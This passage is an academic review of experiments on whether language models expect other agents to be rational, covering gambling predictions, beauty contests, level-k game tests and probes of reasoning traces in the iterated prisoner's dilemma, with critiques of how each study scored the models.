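Liu and colleagues argue that language models, like people, tend to treat others as rational, and that this could make the models' behaviour look more human than it is. The evidence for this is incomplete. The Bayesian model of choice assumes a noisy chooser who picks each option with probability proportional to exp(U), where U is the option's total value. This is a Boltzmann policy with β fixed at 1, a much weaker form of rationality than always taking the best gamble. Liu and colleagues also note that they had no data on how people predict others' choices in the gambling task, though earlier research suggests that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than themselves.

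### How this differs from the small observers

The recurrent observers on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark also predicted efficient movement from nearly every agent, but probably for a different reason. Their training contained no inefficient agents, whereas text contains plenty of foolish decisions. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing removes many mistakes from the text that models learn from, but GPT-4o's answers about monkeys show that it had learned an alternative to assuming rationality.

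The stimuli also differ. A gamble written in words gives every payoff and probability, whereas an observer watching a grid has to work out from the scene which path is shorter. A model that reasons step by step can simply calculate which gamble is worth more and give that as its answer. The answer may then reflect the easiest calculation rather than a considered view of people.

The most important difference is that the gambling task has no familiarisation trials, so the model never sees the person's earlier choices. The experiment therefore measures the model's prior, while the irrational-agent task measures whether an agent's history changes the prediction. A closer equivalent would show the model eight choices by one person, either all of the worse gamble or all of the better one, and then ask for the probability that the person takes the better gamble in a ninth problem.

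### Opponents who reason to a limited depth

Guessing games test a related expectation about how many steps other players reason. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft, cites a 2025 comparison of guesses in beauty contests, where players usually aim for two-thirds of the average guess. Leading models guessed about 18, while people guessed about 37. If the target was two-thirds, the best guess against an average of 37 is about 25, and 18 is the best guess against an average of 27. The models would then have expected deeper reasoning than people show, consistent with the gambling results.

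Teo's experiments used Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In a ten-round game, groups of four decided how much to contribute to a shared pot. Each contribution benefits everyone but costs the contributor. People's contributions usually decline over the rounds. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and didn't drop in the final round, when there is nothing left to gain from others' goodwill. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for each type of game and don't update it as they see others play.

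Flat contributions are weak evidence that the models do not update their beliefs, because the other members of each group were copies of the same model. Even a player that did update its beliefs would have little reason to change its contribution if the others kept theirs steady. *BehaviorBench* (2026) avoids this problem by having models play beauty contests against records of human play, and notes that most earlier work had language models play one another. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses bots with simple rules, such as keeping a move after a win and changing it after a loss. Such a bot is easy to exploit, but a model can do so by learning the rule, without representing how rational the bot is.

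The most relevant test of 2026 models comes from Zhang and Sarkar's *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026). They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro four games in which each depth of reasoning, up to nine or ten steps, leads to a different move. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's depth. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the depth from them.

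Zhang and Sarkar generated the past moves with a formula of the same form as the Boltzmann policy. Its parameter λ corresponds to β, with moves' values scaled from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In one game, players request an amount from 50 to 70 and get a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent. Under the formula, an opponent that reasons one step ahead makes its best request about 96% of the time at λ = 10, 30% at λ = 3 and 10% at λ = 1. An opponent choosing at random would make that request 5% of the time, so at λ = 1 the history contains little information about the opponent's depth of reasoning.

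The models' accuracy at λ = 10 varied greatly between games:

| Game | Opponent's depth described | Opponent's past moves shown |
|---|---|---|
| Money request | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in each range for described opponents, and it usually stopped one step short for opponents at the deeper levels. Its individual steps were correct, so it could compute best replies. The errors began at about the point where the prompt switched from describing the deeper opponents in words to giving their level as a number, so the model may have misread the numbering.

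The low scores for past moves are doubtful evidence of a failure to infer depth, which is how Zhang and Sarkar interpret them. A move is scored as correct only if it is the best reply to an opponent that never makes mistakes, but the opponent in the history does make them, and the best reply to such an opponent can be quite different.

In the Nash demand game, both players ask for between 1 and 20. If the two requests add up to 20 or less, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise the lower bidder gets 80% of their request and the other gets nothing. A player that doesn't reason about others asks for 20, an opponent one step deeper asks for 19, and the scoring expects the model to ask for 18. But at λ = 10, the formula makes this opponent ask for 19 only 41% of the time, and usually for less. These are the average payoffs against it:

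| Model's request | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 18 (scored as correct) | 5.9 |
| 17 | 8.9 |
| 16 | 10.2 |
| 15 | 10.5 |
| 14 | 10.4 |

A model that took the opponent's unreliability into account would ask for 15, earn nearly twice as much as the answer scored as correct, and get no credit. Models may also have lost credit for taking unreliability into account in the money-request game. Against the deepest opponent, they identified its usual request almost perfectly, but in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70 when the scoring expected 50. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back on the request of a player that doesn't reason about others. But this opponent makes its usual request only about 76% of the time, so asking for 50 earns about 68 points on average, while asking for 70 always earns 70.

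This doesn't show that the models allowed for the noise. They might have chosen 70 because it looked safe, or made unrelated mistakes in the demand game. But the experiment already has much of what is needed to test whether models adapt to irrationality. Researchers could rescore the recorded moves by their average payoff against the noisy opponent, and check whether the models move towards safer requests as λ falls. They could also ask the models how often the opponent makes its best move. The current experiment tests whether the models can infer how many steps an opponent reasons, not how reliably it acts. No experiment described here tests whether a language model can judge an agent's efficiency from its path through a scene.

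### What written reasoning shows

Models that reason step by step sometimes write about what their opponent is thinking. When the models in Zhang and Sarkar's study inferred depth from past moves, each was more accurate in trials where its reasoning mentioned that the opponent was considering the model's own choice. Sonnet 4.6 was right in 40.3% of these trials and 19.3% of the others. DeepSeek v4 Pro was right in 21.4% and 10.4%, respectively.

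Zhang and Sarkar say that explicit reasoning of this kind substantially improves performance, and that better models do more of it. Their figures contradict the second claim. Of the four models, Sonnet 4.6 wrote about the opponent's reasoning least often, in only 6% of trials, but its overall accuracy works out to about 21%, compared with 17% to 18% for the others. The first claim may confuse cause and effect, since a model might write more about its opponent in games or histories that are easier to interpret.

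*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model's reasoning sentence by sentence. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (2025) played 250 games of the iterated prisoner's dilemma against five opponents with fixed strategies. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, one copied the model's last move (tit for tat), and one cooperated until the model first defected, then always defected. After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers interrupted the model with multiple-choice questions about which opponent it faced and what it would do, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

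Against the opponent that always defected, the model's answer about the opponent typically settled 29% of the way through the reasoning, while its choice of action settled only at 98%. Changes in its answer about the opponent also predicted later changes in its choice of action better than the reverse. Deleting single sentences, such as one summarising the opponent's record, changed the model's predictions for later sentences, so the written reasoning had some effect. But the questions may have prompted the model to classify its opponent when it would not otherwise have done so, and rereading the record could have changed both answers at different speeds.

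The results for the random opponent show that the model can choose the best action without reliably identifying its opponent. By the end of its reasoning, the model identified this opponent with an accuracy of only 0.26, when guessing among five types would give 0.20. It still gave defection an average probability of 0.87. The model tended to defect when uncertain, and defection happens to be the best action against an opponent that plays at random. Someone who saw only the moves might conclude that the model had recognised an irrational opponent.

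Tit for tat produced the opposite result. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong answer about this opponent, the model had identified it correctly earlier and then changed its answer. Some of these errors are excusable because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit for tat looks the same as an opponent that always defects. A model given such a record can at best divide its belief between the two.

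A model's written reasoning can also leave things out. In one round against tit for tat, the researchers translated a layer's activations into the words they make more likely, and found "exploit" among the top candidates 605 tokens before the model wrote it. This suggests the idea was active before it appeared in the text. But the word alone doesn't show who was exploiting whom, or whether the model considered its opponent rational.

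A sentence such as "the opponent is playing randomly" is a testable hypothesis about the model's predictions. Researchers could keep the record of play fixed, replace that sentence with "the opponent is choosing carefully", and compare the probabilities the model gives each possible next move. If the probabilities stayed the same, the sentence had no effect on the prediction, even if it was true.
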